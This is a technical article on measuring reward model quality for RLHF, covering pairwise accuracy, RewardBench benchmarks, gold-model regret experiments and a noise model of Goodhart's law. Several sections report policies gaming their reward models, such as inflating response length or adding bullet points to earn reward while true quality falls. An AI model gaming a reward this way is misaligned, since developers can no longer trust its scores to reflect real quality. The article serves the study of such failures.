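# Measuring reward model quality: pairwise accuracy, reward variance, calibration and item response theory

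## How reward models are trained, used and scored

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, which serves as a proxy for human preference or correctness. Developers use reward models because many qualities they want in a language model, such as helpfulness or good judgement about when to refuse, are hard to write as a formula but fairly easy to recognise in an example. They collect judgements about examples, fit a reward model to those judgements, and use its scores to train the language model. This procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), helped turn raw text predictors into assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. The language model being trained is called the policy, written π, and π(y|x) is the probability that it answers prompt x with response y.

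Anyone who runs RLHF must choose a reward model before the training run starts. They usually compare reward models by accuracy, the fraction of held-out pairs in which the model gives the higher score to the response people preferred. Whether the most accurate reward model is the right choice depends on where its scores come from and how the training algorithm uses them.

### From preference pairs to a score

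Annotators see a prompt with two responses and mark the better one. Each judgement yields a prompt x, a chosen response y_c and a rejected response y_r. Some projects ask annotators to rank K responses, which gives K(K−1)/2 pairs. Annotators for OpenAI's InstructGPT ranked four to nine responses per prompt (Lambert, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025), which gives 6 to 36 pairs. Language models can also label pairs. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained some of their reward models on 270,000 pairs that GPT-4o had judged.

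To get from comparisons to scores, developers rely on a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The Bradley-Terry model supposes that every item has a hidden positive strength p, and that item i beats item j with probability p_i / (p_i + p_j). Writing each strength as the exponential of a score r, which may be any number, gives

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

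The gap between two scores therefore implies a probability. A gap of 0 means an even chance, a gap of 1 means that 73% of judgements should favour the higher-scored response, and a gap of 3 means 95%. Training looks for the scores that make the recorded judgements most probable, which amounts to minimising the average over all pairs of

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big).$$

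The loss is 0.69 for a pair with equal scores. It falls to 0.13 if the chosen response scores two points higher than the rejected one, and rises to 2.13 if it scores two points lower. Training therefore adjusts scores most for pairs in the wrong order, and widening an already wide gap reduces the loss only slightly.

A reward model usually starts as an ordinary language model. Developers add a small linear layer that converts the model's internal state at the last token (the last word fragment of the response) into a single number, then train the whole model on the loss above. After training, it scores each response on its own. An alternative is the generative reward model, a language model that writes out a verdict or a rating in words.

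The loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding a constant to every score doesn't change it. The constant could differ between prompts, because both responses in a training pair answer the same prompt. A score of 3 therefore means little by itself, and a response that scores 3 on one prompt need not be better than one that scores 2 on another. Scoring responses on a single scale also assumes that preferences are consistent enough to fit on one. *Lecture 8*, on the website of Lambert's book, lists ways this assumption fails. Preferences drift while people label, change with the framing, are sometimes circular (A over B, B over C, but C over A), and mix several qualities that one score has to combine.

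### Selecting responses and training the policy

The simpler use of a reward model is best-of-N sampling. The policy writes N responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user receives the response with the highest score. In an example from Lambert, four responses score 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, and the first one wins. The policy's parameters stay as they were. (If developers go on to fine-tune the policy on the winners, the method is rejection sampling.)

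Best-of-N still changes the distribution of responses. The standard measure of this change is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average, over responses from the new distribution, of the logarithm of the ratio of new probability to old. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, use the formula log N − (N−1)/N, which gives 0.6 for N = 4, 1.8 for N = 16 and 5.9 for N = 1,000. The divergence grows slowly with N, but a larger N also makes it more likely that the selected response is one the reward model has overrated. Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment*, take this risk into account when choosing N, because errors in the score can lead to overoptimisation, where the score keeps rising while true quality falls.

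Policy-gradient training changes the policy itself. In each round the policy answers a batch of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and the algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters. Every response pushes the parameters in the direction that would make it more probable, and the algorithm multiplies that push by the response's advantage, meaning how far its score lies above what is typical for the prompt. Responses with a negative advantage become less probable. A frozen copy of the starting policy, π_ref, serves as an anchor, and the objective charges the policy for moving away from it:

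$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot|x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|x) \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big) \Big].$$

The coefficient β controls the size of the penalty for drift. With a high β the policy keeps more of what it learned in earlier training, and with β = 0 training optimizes the score without penalizing drift. Practice varies a good deal. Malik and colleagues mostly trained with β = 0.05, while Gao and colleagues set it to zero in nearly all their runs. Lambert notes that many recipes for training reasoning models also leave the penalty out. In that kind of training, a program can often check the answer and supply the reward.

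Three algorithms dominate this literature, and they differ mainly in how they compute the advantage:

- Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) trains an additional network to predict the reward still to come at each token, uses that prediction as the baseline, and clips the objective so that no single update moves the policy too far.
- REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) samples several responses to one prompt and compares each score with the average of the others.
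- Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) also samples a group, subtracts the group's mean score, divides by its standard deviation, and keeps PPO's clipping.

All three use the distances between scores. Best-of-N uses only the order, and really only the top of it.

In policy-gradient training, the reward model scores on-policy responses, which the current policy has just generated and which change as the policy learns. Benchmarks contain off-policy responses, which other models or people wrote earlier. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that benchmark accuracy may mislead when the two kinds of response differ substantially. Malik and colleagues also apply these terms to reward models, calling one "off-policy" if it was trained from a different base model than the policy.

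### Pairwise accuracy

Let r* be the gold reward, the standard that counts as true quality, whether it stands for human judgement or for something an experimenter has built. For a prompt x and a distribution D over pairs of responses, Razin and colleagues define accuracy as

$$\mathrm{acc}_{x,D}(r) = \mathbb{E}_{\{y,y'\} \sim D}\Big[\mathbb{1}\big[\mathrm{sign}(r(x,y) - r(x,y')) = \mathrm{sign}(r^*(x,y) - r^*(x,y'))\big]\Big],$$

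where the indicator 𝟙 equals 1 if the two signs agree and 0 otherwise. For a set of prompts one takes the mean.

Suppose people rank four responses to a prompt, from best to worst, as A, B, C and D, and a reward model scores them 2.0, 2.3, 0.4 and −1.0. The four responses make six pairs.

| Pair, better response first | Scores | Gap | Right order? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 2.0 and 2.3 | −0.3 | no |
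| A, C | 2.0 and 0.4 | 1.6 | yes |
| A, D | 2.0 and −1.0 | 3.0 | yes |
| B, C | 2.3 and 0.4 | 1.9 | yes |
| B, D | 2.3 and −1.0 | 3.3 | yes |
| C, D | 0.4 and −1.0 | 1.4 | yes |

The reward model orders five of the six pairs correctly, an accuracy of 83%. A second reward model that ordered A and B correctly but swapped C and D would also reach 83%. However, best-of-4 returns B, the second-best response, with the first model and A, the best response, with the second.

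Accuracy depends on the order of the scores, not on the size of the gaps between them. Applying any strictly increasing function f to every score leaves accuracy unchanged, because f(u) > f(v) exactly when u > v. Dividing the four scores by 100 keeps the accuracy at five in six, although the Bradley-Terry probability that A beats D drops from 95% to just under 51%. Taking exponentials turns the scores into about 7.4, 10.0, 1.5 and 0.4, which widens the gaps at the top of the scale and narrows those at the bottom, but the accuracy is still five in six. Best-of-N would pick the same response in each case, while a policy-gradient algorithm would in general receive different advantages (GRPO's division by the standard deviation undoes the division by 100 but not the exponential).

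### RewardBench and RewardBench 2

Before 2024, developers mostly measured accuracy on held-out portions of their own preference data. Annotators disagree so often in such data that accuracy tops out between 60 and 70%, according to *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024). To address this, the paper introduced RewardBench, a public benchmark. Each item has a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one, and a person can verify the reason for the preference. The reward model scores the two responses separately and gets the item right if the chosen one scores higher, so guessing gives an accuracy of 50%.

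The benchmark's core has 2,985 items in four sections: ordinary chat (358), chat with deliberately deceptive wrong answers (456), safety (740) and reasoning (1,431). Many of the reasoning items pair working code with a buggy version. Older preference test sets form a fifth section, which gets half weight because it is noisy. The best open model in the 2024 paper scored 89.0.

Scores that high left little room for improvement on the benchmark. RewardBench 2, from Malik and colleagues, has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of which are real user queries not used in earlier benchmarks. In five of its six domains (factuality, precise instruction following, mathematics, safety and focus), the reward model scores four responses to each prompt. Exactly one response is correct, and the model earns a point only if it scores that response above the other three. Random guessing would score about 25%. The responses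 come from 20 models, and some are written by humans. The labelling method depends on the domain. For factuality, two language models had to agree on which answers were accurate. For instruction following, small programs checked constraints such as avoiding a given letter.

The sixth domain, Ties, is scored on the size of the gaps between answers' scores as well as on their ranking. Its 102 prompts each have several correct answers, as when a user asks for a colour of the rainbow. Part of the score depends on whether every correct answer outranks every incorrect one. The rest depends on whether the margin between correct and incorrect answers exceeds the spread among the correct ones. The overall result is the plain average of the six domains. Leading reward models scored 20 or more points lower on this benchmark than on the first RewardBench.

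### Gold rewards and predictive validity

Benchmarks come with labels, but a trained policy writes new responses that nobody has judged. Checking whether these responses are better takes many judgements, at many points in training and for many reward models, and human labels on that scale cost too much. Gao and colleagues used a large reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human annotators. This gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the one it scored higher as preferred. The researchers trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of those labels. They then optimised a policy against each small model and used the gold model to score the resulting policy's responses.

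Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, made the design go further. They trained ten reward models on copies of one dataset in which they had flipped different shares of the labels, and let each of the ten take a turn as gold while the other nine served as imperfect stand-ins. That gives 90 combinations. For each they asked about policy regret, the gold reward that a developer loses by optimising the stand-in instead of the gold reward itself. Their working measure compares two gains over the starting policy π₀:

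$$\frac{G(\pi) - G(\pi_0)}{G(\pi^*) - G(\pi_0)},$$

where G is the average gold reward, π the policy optimised against the stand-in, and π* the policy optimised in the same way against the gold model. If π* gains 2 points and π gains 1.5, the ratio is 0.75 and the developer has forgone a quarter of the possible improvement.

Gold models remain in use. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) reports experiments in which a 13-billion-parameter gold model grades the answers of a 1-billion-parameter policy on 500 held-out prompts. Using a gold model makes measurement exact and repeatable, but it leaves out the disagreement found among human annotators. The gold model may also make the same errors as the reward models under test, particularly when all of them were trained from the same base model. The results show how well one reward model substitutes for another, and researchers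 have to assume that they extend to human judgments. Some researchers avoid this assumption by grading the policy on tasks with checkable answers, such as school mathematics, but this narrows the range of behaviour they can study.

Given a standard for judging the finished policy, researchers can test how well a reward-model benchmark predicts the policy's quality. In psychological and educational testing, this property is called predictive validity. An entrance exam has it if the scores track later grades. To check it for a benchmark, researchers score a set of reward models, use each one to select responses or train a policy, and correlate the scores with the results. *PRMB* (2026), which presents a benchmark for counselling dialogues, treats such prediction as a core requirement and checks it with best-of-16 selection. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) describes a check with both best-of-N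 and PPO, using a policy of only half a billion parameters so that any gains come from the reward model's guidance and not from the policy's own ability.

Malik and colleagues report that running RewardBench 2 on a typical 8-billion-parameter reward model takes about eight minutes, whereas the alternative is a full policy training run for every candidate. The time saved is useful only if reward models with higher accuracy scores train better policies, and there is reason to doubt that they do. *R-Align* (2026) reports correlations of only 0.22 to 0.38 between the accuracy of generative reward models and the performance of the policies they trained. Razin and colleagues prove that even a perfectly accurate reward model can train a policy very slowly if it gives the policy's responses scores that are too similar.

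## What pairwise accuracy predicts about the trained policy

A developer who picks a reward model by its accuracy assumes that the more accurate model will train the better policy. *Personalized RewardBench* calls the discrepancy between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the policy it trains the "proxy gap". Its size depends mostly on how the developer uses the scores and how much the candidate reward models differ.

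### Policy regret across ninety pairs

The outcome to predict is policy regret. Wen and colleagues define it for a policy π that has moved no further than some fixed KL divergence from the starting policy π₀:

$$\mathrm{Reg}(\pi) = \frac{\max_{\pi'} G(\pi') - G(\pi)}{\max_{\pi'} G(\pi') - \min_{\pi'} G(\pi')},$$

where G is the average gold reward and π′ ranges over all policies within the same distance of π₀. Regret is 0 for the best policy within reach and 1 for the worst. Nobody can compute this for a language model, since nobody can find the best and worst policies. The researchers therefore use the ratio of gains from the previous section, which they call the normalised drop ratio. It is 1 if the stand-in serves as well as the gold model, and negative if training made the policy worse. Despite the name, high ratios are good, so a useful accuracy measure should correlate positively with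 them.

The ten reward models and the policy all started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The preference data consisted of 112,400 pairs from eight public datasets. The researchers nested the flipped labels, so copies with 10% and 25% flipped, for example, would disagree on 15% of the pairs. They measured accuracy as the agreement between stand-in and gold model on the response pairs in RewardBench, and also used the benchmark's 2,733 distinct prompts for the policy. For best-of-N they set N to 1,280, which required scoring about 35 million responses. For PPO they set β to zero. The same gold model labels the test pairs and grades the policy, which favors accuracy as a predictor more than practice does, since the people who label a benchmark are rarely the people who will use the policy.

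Spearman's rank correlation between accuracy and the drop ratio (1 if two rankings agree completely, 0 if they are unrelated) was 0.753 for best-of-N and 0.610 for PPO. Wen and colleagues also ranked the competing policies and averaged the reciprocal rank of the one from the most accurate stand-in reward model, which gave 0.63 for best-of-N and 0.52 for PPO. This average would be 1 if the most accurate model always produced the best policy, 0.5 if it always produced the second best, and about 0.31 if the model were picked at random from nine. Choosing by accuracy is therefore clearly better than chance, but it often misses the best reward model, and models of similar accuracy produced policies with quite different regret. Wen and colleagues attribute the weaker result for PPO to the algorithm, which they consider less local and less stable than best-of-N.

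The 90 pairs are far from independent, because they come from only ten reward models and, for each method, ten optimised policies. Each reward model appears in 18 pairs, nine times as gold and nine times as stand-in. A single bad PPO run therefore lowers nine of the ratios and inflates nine others, because the same policy supplies the denominator whenever its reward model acts as gold. The pairs also share 45 accuracy values, since A agrees with B exactly as often as B agrees with A. A significance test that treated the pairs as 90 independent observations would greatly overstate the strength of the evidence.

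Wen and colleagues computed the error ranges beside many of their correlations by drawing the test sets 64 times with the same reward models and policies, so the ranges leave out variation from the reward models and policies themselves. An appendix comparison of KL coefficients, which used the same ten reward models, gives a rough idea of how large that variation is. With β = 0, PPO gave a Spearman correlation of 0.484, compared with 0.610 in the main experiment. The correlation was 0.669 at β = 0.05 and 0.627 at β = 0.1, while the average reciprocal rank fell from 0.52 at β = 0 to 0.40 and then 0.38. Wen and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off in which a moderate penalty keeps training stable, and so makes the overall order of the policies easier to predict, but also limits the best reward model's advantage. That is plausible, but the two results at β = 0 differ by 0.13, so small differences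 between settings are hard to trust.

### Which test pairs predict the policy best

How well accuracy predicts the trained policy's performance depends on which pairs it is measured on. Wen and colleagues collected many responses to each prompt, sorted them into bins by gold reward, and built test sets that took the chosen response from one bin and the rejected response from another. For best-of-N, accuracy predicted regret best on pairs of middling and poor responses. For PPO, it did so on pairs of top and middling responses. They attribute the difference to PPO moving the policy further, so that more of its responses have high gold reward and the reward model has to distinguish good responses from very good ones. Distinguishing correct answers from plainly wrong ones, as some benchmarks require, is easier.

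Testing reward models on the policy's own responses gave mixed results. For PPO, accuracy on responses from Llama-3-8B, the model being trained, had a correlation of 0.648 with the outcome, compared with 0.527 for responses from Vicuna-7B and 0.610 for the original RewardBench pairs. For best-of-N, the policy's own responses gave the lowest correlation of the four models tried, at 0.644, and the original pairs gave the highest, at 0.753. Each resampled figure has a range of about 0.04, and using only ten reward models adds a larger uncertainty, so the experiment doesn't show whether on-policy pairs help. It does suggest that the quality of the responses in a pair matters more than which model wrote them.

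The choice of test prompts also matters. Under best-of-N, accuracy on coding prompts was the best predictor of regret on coding prompts (correlation 0.717), and accuracy on mathematics prompts was the best predictor for mathematics (0.610). No other category's correlation with the mathematics outcome exceeded 0.35. Under PPO, however, accuracy on mathematics prompts predicted the mathematics outcome less well (0.145) than accuracy on safety prompts did (0.313). PPO trains one policy on all the prompts together, so what the policy learns from one category can change its answers in another, whereas best-of-N handles each prompt separately. As GPT-4o paraphrased a larger share of the test prompts, the PPO correlation fell steadily, while the best-of-N correlation fell less.

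The study's most practical suggestion is to collect more responses per prompt. Five responses make ten pairs, and accuracy over all ten had a correlation of 0.656 with the best-of-N outcome and 0.671 with the PPO outcome, compared with 0.635 and 0.642 for one pair per prompt. These gains are small and partly due to having more data. But even with the total number of responses fixed, more responses per prompt usually helped more than extra prompts, by a margin that shrank as the test set grew. Other statistics computed on the same five responses, such as rank correlations, had correlations with the outcomes within about 0.03 of accuracy's, except for expected calibration error, which had almost no correlation.

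Labels cost money too, and ranking five responses takes more comparisons than ranking two, so Wen and colleagues simulated annotators who make Bradley-Terry errors and sort the responses by pairwise comparison. With the number of comparisons fixed, more responses per prompt still improved the prediction for best-of-N, but the benefit faded quickly when that number was small. There was no significant advantage for PPO.

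### What accuracy would mean if errors were random

Why should accuracy predict the policy's quality at all? The simplest account treats a reward model's score as the gold reward plus random noise:

$$r = r^* + z, \qquad r^* \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma_{\text{gold}}^2), \qquad z \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma_{\text{noise}}^2),$$

with the noise z independent of the gold reward r* and drawn afresh for each response. Selecting on r then favours responses that are good and also responses with lucky noise. This is the regressional form of Goodhart's law, the rule that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise it. The same thing happens when a school admits the students with the highest marks on one exam: on the next exam they do well, but on average not as well.

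Wen and colleagues write accuracy under this model as an integral and solve it numerically, but there is a simple closed form. Take two responses. The gap between their gold rewards is normal with standard deviation √2·σ_gold, and the gap between their noise terms is normal with standard deviation √2·σ_noise. Divide each gap by its own standard deviation and plot the two results as a point (u, v). The two coordinates are independent standard normals, so every direction from the origin is equally likely. The reward model orders the pair wrongly if u is positive but σ_gold·u + σ_noise·v is negative, or the other way round. Each of these conditions describes a wedge with an angle of arctan(σ_noise/σ_gold). Two such wedges out of a full circle give the error rate, and so

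$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\!\left(\frac{\sigma_{\text{noise}}}{\sigma_{\text{gold}}}\right),$$

where π is the number 3.14159…, not the policy. Without noise the accuracy is 100%, and as the noise grows it approaches 50%. If noise and gold reward have equal variances, the arctangent is π/4 and the accuracy is 75%.

The same model gives the expected benefit of optimisation. For a response with score c, the expected gold reward is

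$$\mathbb{E}[r^* \mid r = c] = \frac{\sigma_{\text{gold}}^2}{\sigma_{\text{gold}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{noise}}^2}\, c.$$

When the two variances are equal, the fraction is one half. If a policy's average score rises by 2 points, 1 point is a gain in gold reward and the other comes from noise in the score.

Half of the promised gain is not the same as half of the possible gain. Suppose both standard deviations are 1 and the developer uses best-of-16. The largest of 16 standard normal draws is 1.77 on average. Scores have a standard deviation of √2, so the winning response scores 2.50 on average, and its expected gold reward is half of that, 1.25. A developer who could select by gold reward directly would get 1.77. The normalised drop ratio is therefore 1.25/1.77, or 0.71. Under this model the ratio is the same for every N, and it depends on the accuracy alone:

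| Accuracy | Noise ÷ gold spread | Gold gain ÷ score gain | Normalised drop ratio, best-of-N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 3.08 | 0.10 | 0.31 |
| 70% | 1.38 | 0.35 | 0.59 |
| 75% | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 80% | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| 90% | 0.32 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

The ratio in the last column rises more slowly at high accuracy. Going from 60% to 70% accuracy nearly doubles it, while going from 90% to 100% adds only 0.05. So even with well-behaved errors, accuracy should distinguish bad reward models from decent ones much better than it distinguishes good ones from each other.

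The formula also explains why one reward model can have very different accuracies on different sets of responses. A reward model with a noise level of 1 has an accuracy of 85% on a benchmark whose responses come from many sources and have a gold standard deviation of 2. On responses from a single policy, with a gold standard deviation of 0.5, its accuracy is only 65%, and the drop ratio falls from 0.89 to 0.45. If each reward model's noise level were the same on both sets, switching from the benchmark to the single policy's responses would lower every model's accuracy without changing their ranking, and a developer could still use the benchmark to choose between them.

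Real reward models don't follow the curve closely. When Wen and colleagues plotted accuracy against the ratio of gold reward to score under best-of-N, they found outliers. The noise model has one free parameter, the ratio of the two standard deviations, so it predicts equal results for reward models with equal accuracy. If their results differ, at least one of the noise model's assumptions is wrong. The errors may depend on something that selection favours, such as length or a confident tone. They may also be larger for some kinds of response, or include rare large errors that barely affect accuracy.

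The shape of the gold-reward curves is stronger evidence of this. In the noise model, the expected gold reward always rises with N, though more slowly than the score. The results roughly matched this when the gold model was trained on unflipped labels, and gold rewards hardly fell as the KL divergence grew. When the gold model was trained on labels with 15% flipped, the gold reward eventually declined for nearly every stand-in, including some about as accurate as stand-ins in the first case. Independent normal noise can't produce such a decline. The errors for these gold and stand-in pairs have some structure that lowers the gold reward under harder selection, and accuracy doesn't measure it.

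### Best-of-16 and PPO on RewardBench 2

The flipped-label experiment studies artificial reward models on a small scale. Malik and colleagues tested whether RewardBench 2 scores predict results for the kind of reward model developers use. They took 113 reward models and used each to choose among 16 responses from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model trained on example answers but not yet on preferences. The questions came from seven standard tests of mathematics, coding, general reasoning, factual knowledge and instruction following. The Pearson correlation between a reward model's average benchmark score and the average result of its selections was 0.87. The benchmark's factuality section was the best single predictor, and its mathematics section predicted results in mathematics and coding particularly well.

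Two features of the design probably strengthened the correlation. The 113 reward models had widely spread scores, which raises any correlation, and Malik and colleagues deliberately chose a fairly weak generator. Stronger models got so many of their 16 responses right that it mattered little which one was chosen, and results on the different tests stopped correlating even with each other. Accuracy should therefore predict best-of-N results less well when the policy is strong.

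For PPO they used 17 reward models, with the same Tulu model as the starting policy, and averaged the trained policies' results over nine tests. Before training, the policy averaged 54.1. Seven of the 17 show the pattern:

| Reward model's starting point and data | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Tulu and Skywork data | 72.6 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Tulu 8B RL, Tulu and Skywork data | 68.5 | 52.4 | 59.8 |
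| Tulu 8B SFT, Skywork data only | 67.1 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| Tulu 8B SFT, Tulu data | 55.5 | 51.5 | 60.7 |
| Tulu 8B SFT, Tulu data | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Tulu 8B SFT, Tulu data | 22.1 | 39.7 | 54.2 |
| Tulu 8B SFT, Tulu data | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |

(The best-of-16 and PPO columns average different tests, so they should only be compared down a column. Malik and colleagues deliberately trained some of the weak reward models on flipped preferences.)

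Very poor reward models led to poor policies. But the nine reward models that matched the policy in lineage and training prompts had benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5, and their policies all scored between 59.5 and 60.7. Among these nine, the correlation between benchmark score and PPO result is about −0.26, which is indistinguishable from zero with so few models. Across all 17 reward models the correlation is 0.72, but it drops to 0.21 when the single reward model that scored 6.1 is removed.

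The levelling off is partly due to how Malik and colleagues scored the runs. They report the best intermediate checkpoint over several hyperparameter settings, so a reward model that improves the policy for a while and then ruins it is scored on the improvement. A developer with a good way to decide when to stop training can also keep that improvement, but one who trains for a fixed number of steps may see larger differences between reward models than the table suggests.

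The reward model in the first row had the highest benchmark score of the 17 and was also the best at best-of-16, but PPO with it improved the policy by only 0.4 points. A reward model that scored 22.1, slightly below random guessing, did about as well. The difference comes from the models' lineage. Tulu 3 and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct descend from the same base model, but different organisations post-trained them differently. All three Llama Instruct reward models did badly in PPO with the Tulu policy, at 54.5 to 56.4. Two Tulu reward models trained only on the Skywork preference data, whose prompts differed from those in the PPO run, were in between, at 57.0 and 58.5. Changing the KL coefficient from 0.05 to 0.0325 didn't remove the gap.

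It isn't obvious why lineage matters so much. The Llama reward models ranked Tulu's responses well in the best-of-16 test, so they can evidently score what the starting policy writes. The problem must arise either on the PPO prompts or as training moves the policy towards responses that it rarely wrote at the start, which a reward model of different origin may score less reliably. A different accuracy benchmark wouldn't have caught the problem. Across the 17 reward models, scores on RewardBench 2, the original RewardBench, RM-Bench and two other test sets had pairwise correlations of 0.89 or higher, and the other four also gave the Llama models high scores. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own base model, instead of downloading the reward model itself.

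### Choosing among good reward models

In practice, people choose between reward models that are all fairly good, and would not consider one that scores 6.1. Among fairly good models, there is less evidence on how well pairwise accuracy predicts the trained policy's performance, and the results are less consistent.

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, used human votes as the outcome instead of a gold model. They picked nine popular reward models with high RewardBench scores and used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to generate 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts. From each reward model's scores they built a separate training set, pairing the top-scored response to each prompt (chosen) with one of random rank (rejected). They trained nine policies on these sets by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes chosen responses more probable relative to rejected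 ones without a reinforcement learning loop. They then put the policies on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers, and collected 12,190 votes over six days in September 2024.

The best of the nine policies had an Arena score of 1216 and the worst 1172. On the site's Elo scale, a 44-point gap means the better policy wins about 56% of the votes. Before this training, the Llama model scored 1178, so four of the nine reward models left it no better or slightly worse, although all nine had done well on RewardBench. Within this group, RewardBench scores correlated negatively with Arena scores.

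Frick and colleagues had built their own benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, to do better. One part has 16,038 pairs of responses with votes from Chatbot Arena users. The other has 2,555 prompts, each with 32 responses from a single model, and a program has checked which responses are correct. Of the dozen statistics the researchers computed on these data, plain pairwise accuracy on the human votes best predicted the Arena scores, ahead of accuracy on the checked answers and several measures of confidence. The correlation was 0.77 overall and 0.80 when they judged each reward model by its weakest categories of prompt instead of its average. They suggest that the policy learns to exploit any weak area during training.

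Rank correlation measures how closely a reward model's ranking of the 20 language models in the 16,038 pairs matches the ranking from human votes. Surprisingly, it had almost no relation to the quality of the trained policy. *Preference Proxy Evaluations*, the online summary by Frick, Li and colleagues, lists scores on difficult prompts that show why. On those prompts, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B ranked the 20 models almost perfectly, with a Spearman correlation of 0.95, but agreed with the voters on only 56.6% of individual pairs, the lowest figure among the nine reward models. Its policy scored 1173. Errors on single pairs cancel out over thousands of comparisons between models, but a policy in training learns from the individual scores.

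Human voters partly favour longer answers, so a reward model that does the same can gain accuracy on their votes. NaiveVerbosityModel, a baseline in the same list that favours longer answers, scored 59.8% on human votes, higher than three of the nine reward models that Frick and colleagues used for training. On the checked answers it scored 46%, worse than guessing. When the researchers adjusted the Arena scores for style, the correlations with human-vote accuracy fell slightly and those with accuracy on the checked answers stayed the same.

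If the nine reward models were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the 0.77 correlation would run from about 0.2 to 0.95, but six of them come in pairs from the same developers. Frick and colleagues also compared many statistics and categories on the same nine outcomes, which inflates the best result. In this experiment, DPO learned only from responses that the starting policy had written, and the chosen ones were best-of-16 selections. The result therefore belongs with the evidence on best-of-N, where accuracy is already a good predictor. The researchers warn that PPO may need different qualities in a reward model.

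*Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team at Nvidia chose the reward model for training reasoning models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. The team used RewardBench scores to shortlist candidates. Reward models with low scores usually produced poorly aligned policies, but the one with the highest score did not necessarily produce the best policy.

The team compared reward models of four sizes, all built on Qwen2.5-Instruct, by training the same 7-billion-parameter policy with each. RewardBench scores rose with size, from 92.0 for the 7-billion-parameter reward model to 95.2 for the 72-billion-parameter one. In the noise model above, that increase in accuracy would raise the drop ratio only from 0.97 to 0.99. The actual differences were much larger. With the smallest reward model, the policy's apparent gains on ArenaHard, a test of answers to difficult user requests,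 came largely from writing longer responses, and much of the improvement vanished once the test controlled for style. With the largest, response length stayed stable, and the policy also did about 3% better on the AIME 2025 mathematics problems. RewardBench ranked the smallest and largest reward models correctly, but the three-point gap didn't show that the policy could exploit the smallest and mostly couldn't exploit the largest. Wang and colleagues suspect that RewardBench is close to saturated above 90, where some of the remaining errors may be mislabelled items.

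Training with the smallest reward model collapsed early unless the team added stabilising measures. With a small KL penalty alone, the best checkpoint before collapse came at step 350. Averaging the loss over each response and squashing extreme rewards moved it to step 950. Training with the largest reward model was stable without these measures. Prompts unlike those in the reward model's own training data also often destabilised the run, so the team used only prompts from that data and excluded the mathematics ones, which had lowered the policy's AIME 2025 score by 2% when included. This fits what Malik and colleagues saw when the reward model and PPO run had different prompts.

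*R-Align* has a cleaner comparison because its two generative reward models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, had nearly the same accuracy. They differed by at most 0.6 points on each of three benchmarks (87.9 and 88.5 on RewardBench 2, for instance). The researchers used each model to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy with the same settings. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but on outside tests the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

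Generative reward models explain their verdicts, so the researchers could check whether the correct verdicts had sound reasons. They used a second language model to compare each explanation with a reference explanation. On RewardBench 2, 37% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts had reasons that didn't match the reference, such as preferring an answer for its bullet points when the real difference was its empathy. For Qwen3-14B the share was 20%. The gap was even wider on the other two benchmarks. A correct verdict counts fully towards accuracy even if its reason is bad, but a reward model that prefers answers for their bullet points lets the policy earn reward by adding them. The comparison shows that reward models with near-identical accuracy can lead to opposite results, but it covers only one pair of models with one run each, so it can't show how often this happens.

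### Errors that accuracy counts alike

Accuracy gives every wrongly ordered pair the same weight. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, worked out which errors ought to matter to a policy-gradient algorithm. They analysed a simplified setting with one prompt, a finite set of responses and exact gradients. In the simplest version of it, the logit of response y (the number that determines its probability) changes at the rate

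$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - \bar r\big),$$

where r̄ is the policy's current average reward. Two kinds of error turn out to be mostly harmless. If a reward model gives a response the wrong score but the score is still below average, the response loses probability anyway, so it hardly matters whether two bad answers are in the right order. And if the starting policy almost never writes a response, its score has almost no influence on training. Benchmarks contain plenty of pairs of both sorts, and a reward model can gain or lose several points of accuracy on them without any effect on the policy.

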